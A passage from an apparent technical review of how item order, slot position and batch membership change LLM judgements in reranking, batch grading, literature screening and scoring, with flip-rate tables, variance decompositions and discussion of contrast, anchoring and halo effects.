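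These separate judgements usually gave most of the probability to very few options. With 20 options per question, the top three held 99.9 percent of Qwen3-8B's probability for 83 percent of the questions in one dataset and 93 percent in another. When shuffling changed the answer, at least one of the two answers was among the top three in over 90 percent of cases, and often both were. So reordering mostly changes which of the few high-probability options comes first, and seldom moves a very improbable one to first place.

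The flip rate rose with the number of options and with the model's uncertainty. This fits the results for thresholds, where most of the movement was near the cut-off. A flip rate measured on one dataset may therefore not apply to another. A set of near-identical CVs will produce more flips than a set with one outstanding applicant, even with the same model and prompt.

### Which slots do models favour?

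Most of the recent tests find an advantage for early slots. Qiao and colleagues placed the relevant passage in each of 20 slots and found that two common rerankers, RankZephyr and First, did worse when that passage came late. Frohmann and colleagues found that the scores untrained Qwen3-4B gave to passages fell steadily from early slots to late ones. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 favoured early items in all ten versions of a test, although the size of the effect varied at least fivefold with the wording of the prompt.

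The CV results show the opposite preference, and the film ranker favored slots a little after the start. None of these curves has the U shape known from "lost in the middle", a finding from 2023 models. Models from the next two years had no common pattern either. In four-option multiple-choice tests, *SCOPE* (2025) found that the Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to pick the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to pick the last.

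Early items have an advantage partly because these models read from left to right. In an experiment in *Lost in the Middle* (2025), several models learned to recall a list in any order. A recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, recalled the first items almost perfectly and usually began with them. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere in the list. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a T5 model to rank films. The gap between its best and worst slots was 0.71 places, compared with 3.09 for a left-to-right model, though the two models also differed in size and training method.

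Search rerankers may also learn to favour early slots from their training lists, but the models in the hiring audit are general-purpose and less likely to have learned this. Position encodings that favour nearby text could then give the last CV an advantage, since it is closest to where the model writes its answer. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for why untrained Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 favour early items.

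How the scores are read out also matters. Frohmann and colleagues append a finished answer with a placeholder grade for each passage and read the probabilities of the possible grades at each placeholder, instead of having the model write its grades. The advantage for early passages appeared when every placeholder was 0 and shrank with a different placeholder. So part of the apparent preference for certain positions comes from the answer template, not from how the model reads the passages.

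A model's scores may favor certain positions without affecting the ranking. Frohmann and colleagues forced documents into particular positions and measured nDCG@10. None of the 18 collections showed a steady advantage for early positions or a U-shaped pattern. Yet the same model's rankings were far from stable.

A position curve can be flat even when order affects individual rankings, because the curve is an average. A passage might gain from the third slot in one list and lose from it in another, depending on what surrounds it, and the two effects cancel out in the average. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports that, for recommendation models, the consistency of the rankings could diverge from the average advantage of each slot, across several models and list lengths. Checking that no slot wins too often therefore doesn't show that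 a model will give the same ranking when the items are reordered.

### Lists of 100 or more

When all 100 passages are in one prompt, shuffling them changes their order but not which passages the model sees. Li and colleagues tested the effect of order this way, using their method of having the model pick the best and worst passage in each call. They used 43 search queries and three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (Qwen3.5, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3). They presented the passages as ranked by BM25, a keyword-matching method, in the reverse of that order, or in random order.

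Reversing the list and shuffling it each lowered nDCG@10 on all three models. The largest drop, 0.131, was for Llama 3.1 8B with the reversed list and was statistically significant. Variation between runs can't explain it, because five repeated runs under identical settings gave the same scores to four decimal places.

The drop can occur without the model's judgement becoming erratic, because BM25 puts likely matches first. A model that prefers early slots benefits from that order and loses the benefit when the list is shuffled. Such a model scores well on a standard benchmark partly because of the order in which the benchmark supplies the candidates. Qiao and colleagues saw a smaller effect with rerankers that use a sliding window. Averaged over ten datasets, shuffling lowered nDCG@10 from 0.511 to 0.498 for RankZephyr and from 0.516 to 0.498 for First. ListT5, which uses a T5 model, only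 fell from 0.491 to 0.488.

Whether the search engine's order works better than a random one depends on whether the list fits into one prompt. When Frohmann and colleagues split 100 documents into five prompts, untrained Qwen3-4B reached an nDCG@10 of 0.370 with the search engine's BM25 order and 0.415 with a random order. The BM25 order puts all the strongest documents into the same prompt, where they compete for the same few grades, while a random order spreads them out.

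Rankings of long lists can be as stable as rankings of short ones. Jina-reranker-v3, a model built for ranking, had a τ-PSI of 0.16 on 16 public collections when it scored 100 passages in one prompt, and 0.18 with 20 passages per prompt. RankZephyr, which goes through the same 100 passages with a sliding window, had a τ-PSI of 0.40. Some of that instability probably comes from the window rather than the model, since a single pass sorts only the top of the list properly.

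The prompts a model was trained on seem to matter more than prompt length itself. Frohmann and colleagues trained their most stable version on prompts with 20 passages, then tested it on other sizes. Its ranking quality and stability held steady with up to 30 passages, but both were worse at 34 and declined further at 40 and 50.

When a model ranks documents in sliding windows, two overlapping windows can put the same pair of documents in opposite orders. Ranking everything in one pass removes these contradictions. *LongRanker* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-3.5, now an old model, produced 67 contradictory pairs per query with windows of 20 documents, 105 with windows of 40 and 158 with windows of 60.

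Larger windows produced more contradictions mainly because they share more pairs. In a single pass over 100 documents, neighbouring windows have 360 pairs in common when the window is 20 and the step 10, and 570 when the window is 40 and the step 20. That puts the contradictions at 19 percent of shared pairs in the first case and 18 percent in the second, so the model's consistency hardly changed. A model that ranks all 100 documents at once, as LongRanker does, can't contradict itself in this way because it judges each list only once, but it could still return a different ranking if the same documents arrived in another order.

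## Does it matter which other items share the prompt?

Shuffling a list leaves the same candidates in the prompt. In batch grading, the other answers in the prompt vary, because a teacher with 2,000 answers and room for 25 per prompt has to split them into batches. The split usually has nothing to do with the quality of any one answer, so it shouldn't affect the grades.

### The random-batch experiment

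Xie and Alanwar tested this on three tasks with 2,000 items each. Two, grading answers to science questions and rating the harmfulness of social-media comments, also appear in their editing experiment. In the third, the model predicts from a Yelp review how many stars the customer gave, and the decision is whether it predicts four or more. The same five models graded every item in three random splits, each dividing the items among 80 prompts, so an item had almost entirely new neighbours in each split and usually a new slot.

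Some decisions would change even if the batch made no difference. To estimate how many, Xie and Alanwar repeated one split with renamed item labels and again with a reworded instruction. They also ran its prompts one at a time instead of in parallel, which changes only the rounding in the processor's arithmetic. Running the prompts one at a time changed 0.5 to 2.1 percent of decisions on comments and answers.

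The table gives the share of decisions that differed between two random splits. The number in brackets is the noise floor, the largest change from any of the three checks. Xie and Alanwar later added the last four models, which are larger, on two of the tasks.

| Model | Harmful comments | Student answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6) | 12.9% (4.7) | 3.9% (2.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2) | 11.7% (4.6) | 3.6% (1.7) |
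| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0% (4.4) | 10.7% (4.2) | 2.9% (1.4) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7% (5.9) | 21.7% (8.4) | 3.5% (2.1) |
| GLM-4 9B | 16.2% (6.5) | 15.6% (8.0) | 2.9% (1.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% (3.8) | 9.1% (2.8) | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% (5.5) | 10.3% (4.7) | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.4% (2.6) | 5.9% (1.8) | not tested |
| GLM-4 32B | 11.1% (3.2) | 10.6% (4.3) | not tested |

With Qwen3-4B, about 258 of the 2,000 student answers (12.9 percent) passed in one split and failed in the other. Rewording the instruction changed the result for about 94. On comments and answers, the excess over the noise floor was 6.5 to 13.3 points for the smaller models and 4.2 to 9.1 for the larger ones. The excess is unlikely to be due to chance, since every 95 percent interval for it lies above 3 points.

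On star ratings, the excess was only 1.4 to 2.0 points. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar had required the lower end of the interval to reach 2 points, and no model met that requirement on this task. They therefore claim the effect only for judgements with real ambiguity.

Comparing two splits understates how many items can change verdict, because an item that gets the same verdict in two batches may get a different one in a third. Over six batches, 24.5 to 49.9 percent of the comments and answers, depending on the model and task, received both decisions at least once.

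Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to which items share the prompt. In an earlier sample of comments, splitting them into different batches changed 25.4 percent of decisions for Qwen3-1.7B, 13.1 percent for the 4B model and 12.9 percent for the 8B model. When the models judged comments one at a time, renaming the labels changed 24.2, 3.2 and 1.1 percent of decisions, respectively. The 8B model was therefore much less sensitive than the 4B model to renamed labels, but only slightly less sensitive to the batch. In the table above, Qwen3-32B does about as badly as Qwen3-8B on comments.

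Real batches are rarely random, since comments may arrive in file order or sorted by topic. Xie and Alanwar compared these two arrangements on Jev, the commercial model, with 16 Chinese comments per request. Regrouping by topic changed 6.7 and 8.7 percent of decisions on the two datasets. Rewording the grading rules changed slightly fewer, 5.8 and 7.1 percent. Both effects were well above Jev's noise floor of under 2 percent.

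### How much comes from order, slot and membership?

To separate the three parts of the context, Xie and Alanwar built three further versions of each split, which changed only some of them.

The separation works because flips behave like variances. Let d be 1 if an item gets a positive decision and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of a positive decision in a random batch. Two independent batches disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice the variance of d. An item that passes in 90 percent of batches, for example, has a variance of 0.09 and a flip rate of 18 percent. The variance then splits into four parts:

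Var(d) = O + S + M + I

- S = Var(E[d | slot]) is the variance of the item's average decision from one slot to another.
- M = Var(E[d | membership]) is the same for different sets of neighbours.
- I = Var(E[d | slot, membership]) − S − M is the interaction, which is positive if certain neighbours matter more in certain slots.
- O = E[Var(d | slot, membership)] is what remains when the slot and the neighbours are fixed, so it comes from neighbour order, plus a little numerical noise.

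Each version of the split measures a different sum of these parts. The last column gives the results for Qwen3-4B on student answers, averaged over all three splits.

| What changes for the item | Parts included | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour order | O | about 9.3% |
| Neighbour order and slot | O + S + I | 12.0% |
| Neighbour order and membership | O + M + I | 12.2% |
| All three | O + S + M + I | 13.5% |

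Replacing all 24 neighbours while the item keeps its slot changes 12.2 percent of decisions, but this overstates the effect of membership because the new neighbours also come in a new order. Reshuffling the old batch, with no new items, changes 12.0 percent. The effect of membership alone is the difference between the last row and the second, which is 1.5 points, or 11 percent of all flips. Similar subtractions give 1.3 points for the slot and 1.4 for the interaction.

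A yes-or-no decision doesn't show how close the item was to the threshold. Xie and Alanwar therefore also treat each decision as depending on whether a hidden score exceeds the threshold, and split the variance of that score into the same four parts. The table gives the range and the average over the five smaller models on comments and answers.

| Source | Share of flips | Share of hidden-score variance due to context |
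|---|---|---|
| Neighbour order | 62–80% (average 73%) | 42–69% (average 56%) |
| Slot | 5–17% (average 12%) | 9–32% (average 22%) |
| Membership | 0–14% (average 8%) | 1–25% (average 15%) |
| Interaction of slot and membership | −2–16% (average 7%) | −7–18% (average 7%) |

A true share can't be negative, so the negative values reflect sampling error. The estimates for membership are also imprecise, and only six of the ten are clearly above zero. Xie and Alanwar got more precise estimates by grading every batch of two splits in nine different orders. There, membership accounted for 11 to 22 percent of the hidden-score variance due to context, and it was clearly above zero for every model and task. Voting over reorderings of the same batch can't remove the variance due to membership.

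The measure they had planned before the runs gave a higher figure, 22 to 44 percent. It subtracted the effect of neighbour order from the effect of new neighbours in the same slot, and the result includes the interaction as well as membership. It also measured the effect of order in five chosen slots, which gave the first slot a fifth of the weight although only one item in 25 sits there. Reordering changes verdicts much less in the first slot than in other slots, so the measure understated the effect of order and overstated the effect of membership.

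With the slots weighted correctly, the range fell to 10 to 30 percent. For this measure to pass, Xie and Alanwar had also required an effect clearly above zero on at least two tasks for at least three models. The original version passes, the corrected one fails, and a third version that uses more of the data passes. They call the result borderline. The nine-order runs are better evidence that it matters which other items share the prompt.

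### The same question in search

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, made a similar separation for search results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a small batch of documents and list the relevant ones. For each query in BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, they picked one relevant document and put it into 30 batches under each of three conditions. They scored each judgment 1 if the model judged the document relevant and 0 if it didn't, then calculated the variance of these scores for each query and averaged over queries.

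| Condition | Variance, 2 documents per batch | Variance, 10 documents per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, same order | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Same documents, shuffled | 0.076 | 0.103 |
| New documents, shuffled | 0.083 | 0.113 |

With ten documents, shuffling them adds 0.041 to the variance, which is 36 percent of the total of 0.113. Drawing new documents adds another 0.010, or 9 percent. The remaining 55 percent occurs even with an identical prompt, because the model picks its words partly at random. Since the flip rate is twice the variance, judgments of the document differ between two runs of an identical prompt 12 percent of the time, and between two random batches 23 percent of the time.

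The 9 percent is close to the average of 8 percent of flips that Xie and Alanwar attribute to membership, but the two figures aren't fully comparable, because Xie and Alanwar's models write the most probable verdict each time and have much less noise. With noise excluded from the search results, new documents account for about a fifth of what remains (0.010 of 0.051). Huang and colleagues call their shares an "empirical heuristic", since the sources of variance aren't fully independent. They also don't give a margin of error, which a difference as small as 0.010 needs. In both studies, though, order and slot together matter several times as much as which items share the prompt.

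In search, a model can reasonably judge a passage differently depending on which other passages share the prompt. Huang and colleagues give the example of a query about the ecological role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage explains that otters control sea urchins, and another that unchecked urchins can devastate kelp. The second passage helps answer the query but never mentions otters, so a model that sees it without the first may judge it irrelevant. Grading students' answers is different, because one student's work has no bearing on whether another's is right.

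### Why small shifts change many decisions

The context accounts for only 6 to 24 percent of the variance in the hidden scores on comments and answers, but it still changes up to 22 percent of decisions because the number of changed decisions grows with the square root of this variance. Most of the remaining variance comes from the items themselves.

Suppose the hidden scores follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and let D be the share of that variance due to context. An item's scores in two independent batches then differ by a random amount with variance 2D, and the average gap between them is 2√(D/π). The decision flips when the threshold falls inside this gap. If the threshold is at the median, where the density of scores is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40 per unit, then

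flip rate ≈ 0.40 × average gap = √(2D) / π

For a threshold at the median, the exact flip rate is arccos(1 − D)/π, where D is the share of variance due to context. With 1 percent of the variance due to context, 4.5 percent of decisions flip, and with 10 percent, 14.4 percent flip. Ten times the variance therefore causes only about three times as many flips, but halving the flips requires cutting the variance to about a quarter. Fewer items lie near a threshold away from the median, so fewer decisions flip there. For small D, moving the threshold h standard deviations from the median multiplies the flip rate by about e^(−h²/2), which is 0.61 at one standard deviation.

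Gemma 4 E4B's results illustrate the relation. Context accounts for an estimated 5.7 percent of the variance on student answers and 0.5 percent on star ratings, a ratio of about eleven, while the flip rates are 10.8 and 3.1 percent. These figures don't test the statistical model, because Xie and Alanwar estimate the variance from the flips. They did test the model on patterns it had not been fitted to, and it predicted the share of comments and answers that receive both decisions over six batches with an average error of 0.4 percentage points.

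The model still simplifies by assuming that the context adds the same amount of variance to every item and that one hidden score underlies all levels of a scale. If that were true, the estimated share wouldn't depend on the threshold, but for harmful comments it varies by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8.

### Why accuracy hardly registers the change

A developer would normally check a batched grader against human labels. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. When the five smaller models graded comments and answers in batches of 25 instead of one at a time, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.033 to +0.010. A change of that size would pass most validation checks.

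One explanation is that errors can move from some items to others while their number stays the same. If a share e₁ of the decisions is wrong in one split, e₂ is wrong in another, and e₁₂ is wrong in both, then

flip rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

Suppose the model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong in each split. Its accuracy is 80 percent both times, but the number of decisions that flip can be anywhere from zero, if the same 20 are wrong, to 40, if the two sets of errors don't overlap. For the error rates Xie and Alanwar measured, 20 to 38 percent, equal accuracy would be compatible with any flip rate from zero to at least 41 percent.

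AUROC is also insensitive because, in the hidden-score model, random variation from the context lowers it in proportion to D, whereas flips grow with √D. For example, a grader might have an AUROC of 0.80 once its scores are averaged over many batches. If the context contributes 10 percent of the variance among items with the same label, AUROC in a single batch falls only to 0.79, but about 12 percent of the decisions would differ between two batches if the threshold is halfway between the positive and negative items.

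The search experiment shows the same thing more directly. With ten documents per batch, the model found the relevant document 27 or 28 percent of the time under all three conditions, although the variance nearly doubled.

Batching raised AUROC on comments by 0.011 to 0.057 for the four larger models, because they gave many comments the same level when judging them alone and spread them out more in batches. Even so, dividing the comments into different batches changed 8 to 15 percent of these models' decisions.

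### Screening papers for a literature review

Researchers who write systematic reviews must choose which of hundreds or thousands of papers to read in full, and many now ask a language model to screen the titles and abstracts. If the model wrongly excludes a relevant paper, the researchers may never read it.

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, compared screening papers one at a time with screening them in batches of 20. They used five software engineering reviews with 6,642 papers in total. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6 to 26.7 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions and 1.3 to 14.0 percent of GPT-5 mini's.

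Because they used only one arrangement of batches, their results can't separate the effect of which papers shared a batch from the effects of order, slot or the different prompt format. The two models also differ in how noisy their decisions are. When they added a sentence to the batched prompts stating what share of the papers was relevant, none of Llama's 6,642 decisions changed, so noise explains little of the effect for Llama, at least within batched prompts. The same sentence changed 0.9 to 9.3 percent of GPT-5 mini's decisions, so part of its batch effect may be noise.

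One review of 2,048 papers, 71 of them relevant, shows how an overall score can hide changes in individual decisions. Batching raised Llama's F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, from 0.37 to 0.46. Among the decisions that changed, 29 became correct and 85 became wrong. Llama newly included 101 papers, only 29 of them relevant, and dropped 13 relevant ones it had included before. F2 rose because it gives more weight to the net gain of 16 relevant papers than to the 72 irrelevant ones. A review team might well accept that trade, but they couldn't see it from the higher score alone.

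Batching raised the share of papers Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in the four reviews where at most 17.4 percent of papers were relevant, and lowered it by 25.3 points in the one review where 53 percent were. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards including a middling share of each batch, but one balanced review isn't enough to establish this.

Repeating a run with the same procedure can also change many decisions. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reports two GPT-5.4 runs with nominally identical settings on the same 1,131 records, screened for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. Each run kept 42 to 45 percent of the records and found 82 to 83 percent of those that the researchers later confirmed as eligible. Yet the runs disagreed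 on 94 records, or 8.3 percent, and only one run kept 29 of the eligible records. In such a system, an 8 percent flip rate between two batch arrangements would be little evidence that the arrangement mattered.

### Does a smaller batch help?

Most of the change in decisions comes with the first few neighbours, so reducing the batch size has limited benefit. In Xie and Alanwar's study, the smaller models changed 9 to 16 percent of their decisions on comments and answers when given five items per prompt instead of one, and 12 to 23 percent when given 50.

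In the search experiment, going from two to ten documents roughly tripled the variance due to shuffling, from 0.013 to 0.041. The variance due to new documents rose only from 0.007 to 0.010. Larger batches seem to matter mainly because they have more slots and possible orders, though this evidence comes from one model.

Studies of accuracy are more reassuring. Pipal and colleagues had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. For six of the models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 points of accuracy with one. Several models were better at classifying a tweet's topic, one of the four variables, in large batches, perhaps because the other tweets helped them distinguish the categories. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, partly because their output was often unreadable.

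These results don't conflict with the flip rates. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout, so they couldn't tell whether a different batch would have changed a tweet's label. They point out that the accuracy lost to batching is smaller than the 6 to 21 percent of cases in which human coders disagree. Comparing the loss with human disagreement is a fair way to judge a dataset's average quality, but it doesn't account for individual decisions that change while overall accuracy stays the same.

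The batch size at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the model and the task:

- In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, the accuracy of three Qwen3 models held up with fewer than 16 items per prompt for sorting news articles and fewer than 8 for maths problems. It fell sharply in larger batches.
- Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, screened 790 references for a medical review. By Hida and colleagues' account, GPT-5 mini found a steady share of the relevant ones with up to about 150 to 200 references per prompt, then did much worse.
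- *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) tested ten items per prompt on political science texts. Average F1, a balance of precision and recall, changed by −0.025 to +0.010 depending on the model. But Gemma 4 26B returned unusable output for 72 percent of the items on one task, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68 percent on another.

A developer would notice missing or malformed output, which a simple check can catch. A flipped verdict looks like any other.

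### When the effect is small

Star ratings are an easy case. The smaller models separated reviews with four or more stars from the rest with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on comments and answers. When they judged reviews one at a time, the probability of a positive decision was between 0.1 and 0.9 for only 1.4 to 4.7 percent of them, so few reviews were close enough to the threshold for a new batch to move them across it.

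How many decisions change also depends on what is being decided. A new split changed the predicted number of stars for 16 to 21 percent of reviews, which affects anyone who uses the exact ratings. But most of these ratings moved by one star and stayed on the same side of the four-star threshold. If the decision had been whether a review gets five stars, rather than at least four, 5.5 to 6.8 percent of decisions would have changed, roughly twice as many.

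On harder tasks, a model's confidence only weakly predicts which verdicts will hold when the batch changes. Verdicts flipped between splits 14 to 38 percent of the time for comments and answers the model was unsure about when judging them alone, and 6 to 21 percent of the time for those it was sure about. Having a human review only the items the model was unsure about would therefore miss many of the verdicts that depend on the batch.

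## In which direction do the other items push a judgement?

A flip rate counts how many decisions change, but not which way they change. If strong neighbours reliably lowered grades, a teacher could at least predict which students lose out in a given batch. Research on human judgement suggests four patterns to look for:

- *Contrast*: strong neighbours lower a score. Ben's decent answer gets a lower grade after three excellent answers than after three poor ones.
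- *Anchoring*: a score moves towards a number already in the prompt. An essay that would get 4 out of 5 gets 3 when the prompt mentions an earlier score of 2.
- *Similarity*: a new option takes share mainly from the option it resembles. A second pizzeria draws customers from the first one and few from the curry house.
- *Attraction*: an option that is worse in every respect than one of its rivals, a decoy, helps that rival. A flat looks better next to one that is smaller and costs more.

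These patterns can push a judgement in opposite directions. If Ana gets a low grade just before Ben, contrast would raise Ben's grade and anchoring would lower it. If an applicant's CV appears next to a weaker version of itself, similarity would hurt the better version and attraction would help it.

### Grades after strong and weak documents

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of contrast in batch grading, on models that are now old. It used ten search queries and passages that human assessors had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (contains the exact answer). In each of 20 trials per query, the researchers put the same grade-2 passages at the end of two batches, one that opened with grade-3 passages and one that opened with grade-0 passages. A grader that judged each passage on its own would give these final passages the same scores in both batches.

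The table gives the average score of the final passages over the ten queries, for batches with four opening and four final passages and for batches with eight of each.

| Model | 4 + 4, relevant opening | 4 + 4, irrelevant opening | 8 + 8, relevant opening | 8 + 8, irrelevant opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
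| LLaMA2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

In the shorter batches, all four models gave lower scores after relevant passages than after irrelevant ones, by 0.39 to 0.59 points on average. The gap was much larger for some queries. For a question about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-3.5 gave the final eight passages an average of 0.61 after relevant passages and 1.84 after irrelevant ones. Human assessors had shown the same tendency in a 2013 experiment.

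LLaMA2-70B is the exception. Its gap was no longer significant with four opening and eight final passages, and it reversed with eight of each. The reversal is weak, at 0.05 points and p = 0.049, and two of the ten queries still showed clear contrast. Chen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the reversal may be a form of anchoring, because human assessors who see a highly relevant document first sometimes rate the second one higher too.

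The experiment has no scores for passages judged alone, so it can't show whether relevant opening passages lower the later scores or irrelevant ones raise them. In most cases, the scores after irrelevant passages were closer to the human grade of 2. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the opening passages' text from the effect of the grades the model gave them, because the model has both when it scores the rest.

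In December 2025, Chen, Fang and colleagues repeated the design with 49 queries on GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models. They added a personality description to the prompt and tested whether this narrowed the gap in eight set-ups per model. Describing an emotionally stable person narrowed it in six of the eight on every model. Describing an agreeable person narrowed it in all eight on both Llama models but in none on GPT-3.5.

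A description with no effect would narrow the gap in about half of the set-ups by chance, so six out of eight is modest evidence. The researchers also counted how often the gap narrowed, not by how much, and didn't check whether the scores became more accurate. They measured only the size of the gap, so their results don't show its direction.

### Accepting one proposal after another

Newer commercial models show some contrast too. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three models the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and had them accept or reject each proposal in turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 percent of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that followed an acceptance.

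Part of this 6.4-point gap would arise even if the verdicts didn't influence one another. Each proposal appears only once per batch, so after the model accepts a good one, there is one fewer good proposal left. If the model always accepted the same proposals, this alone would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. The 95 percent interval for the measured gap is 3.9 to 8.9 points, so some contrast probably remains.

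Li and Ding's statistical model avoids this problem by estimating the quality of each proposal separately:

P(accept) = σ(θ + βy + γf + u)

Here θ is the proposal's quality, y is 1 if the model accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it didn't, and f is 1 only for the first proposal in a batch. The term u makes a whole batch more lenient or stricter, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. The estimate of β was negative for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so accepting one proposal made each model less likely to accept the next. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect reached back three proposals.

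The term u works in the opposite direction, because it makes the verdicts within a batch lenient or strict together. For GPT-5.4-mini, u has a standard deviation of about 1.08. A proposal with a 50 percent chance of acceptance in an average batch would have a 75 percent chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and a 25 percent chance in one that much stricter. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so this variation can't come from which proposals were in the batch. A model can therefore show contrast between neighbouring proposals and still accept unusually many in the batch.

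Putting items into batches can also shift the average verdict. Xie and Alanwar had models flag harmful comments one at a time and in batches of 25. In batches, the share flagged fell from 49 to 31 percent for Gemma 4 E4B and from 59 to 43 percent for Granite, stayed at 48 percent for GLM-4 9B, and rose from 58 to 60 percent for Qwen3-4B.

On student answers, the two models that had moved furthest apart reversed direction. Qwen3-4B passed 43 percent of answers when it graded them one at a time and 34 percent when it graded them in batches, while Gemma 4 E4B's pass rate rose from 46 to 48 percent. Contrast doesn't obviously explain these shifts, since random neighbours should help some items and hurt others. A developer would have to measure the direction for each model and task.

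### Scores already in the prompt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested for anchoring in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* by having eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading rules. In another, the researchers added that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. They drew this score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. They made 192,000 calls in all.

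| Model | Change in average score | Change in share scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 points |

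Scores fell clearly for the first five models, barely for the next two and not measurably for Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the drop shows no simple trend with model size, even within the Llama family.

On a creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned only a revision, and 4.36 when it also gave the attempt number and a prior score. The size of the prior score made almost no difference, so a 1.0 lowered the new score about as much as a 3.9. On a text about relativity, though, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. An instruction to ignore the history removed this relationship, but scores still fell by 0.46 points overall, compared with 0.43 without the instruction.

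Every prior score was below the acceptance threshold of 4, so the models may have treated a prior score as a sign that the text had already failed once. Showing that prior scores can pull a judgement both up and down would require testing high scores as well. The attempt number may also have had its own effect.

A second experiment gives better evidence that models move towards an earlier verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 219 marketing messages that an older classifier had sorted correctly into three categories, and showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each. Its accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent, and it chose that wrong label for 18.7 percent of the messages, up from 11.4 percent.

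In both experiments the earlier verdict was about the same item, but in batch grading the earlier verdicts are about other items. A previous reviewer's opinion of an essay is more relevant to its grade than the grade of a different essay is. These results therefore don't show that a low grade for Ana lowers Ben's grade. The results for research proposals suggest the opposite effect.

Earlier items can also influence later judgements when no scores are involved. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models on product choices, using cues that lead people to focus on either quality or price. Cues attached to earlier items in the prompt shifted the choice on a later question that had no cue. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effects of context. But only a quarter of the combinations of model and cue showed the expected change in the weight given to price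 and quality, so the models' choices seem to shift for a different reason than people's do.

### One impression across several sub-scores

A related effect can occur with a single item. If a model scores an essay's grammar, argument and structure in one call, one strong impression can affect all three scores. Psychologists call this the *halo effect* and have studied it in human raters for a century.

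Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the correlation between sub-scores on 977 Brazilian school essays, each given five sub-scores by each of 12 models. Some correlation is legitimate, because good essays tend to do well on every criterion. Sunkavalli therefore removed the part of each sub-score predicted by the essay's overall quality and the model's strictness. The correlation in what remained averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

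When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The shared call evidently accounts for about half of this measure of halo. The rest may come from the model's reading of the essay or from real links between the criteria that the calculation doesn't remove.

It isn't clear that models do this more than people. On one set of English essays that models and people scored on the same criteria, the correlations were 0.07 to 0.36 for the models and 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) nonetheless uses one criterion per call for its main results, citing the research on halo.

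### What should happen when an option is added?

So far the model has scored each item separately. When it has to choose one item from a list, a new item must take its share from somewhere. A simple rule for this comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that each option has a fixed strength v, and that the probability of choosing option i from a set S is its part of the total:

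P(i | S) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ, summed over all options j in S

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A's probability is 3/4. Adding an option C with a strength of 2 lowers A's probability to 3/6 and B's to 1/6, but A is still three times as likely as B. An added option leaves the odds between two existing options unchanged, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

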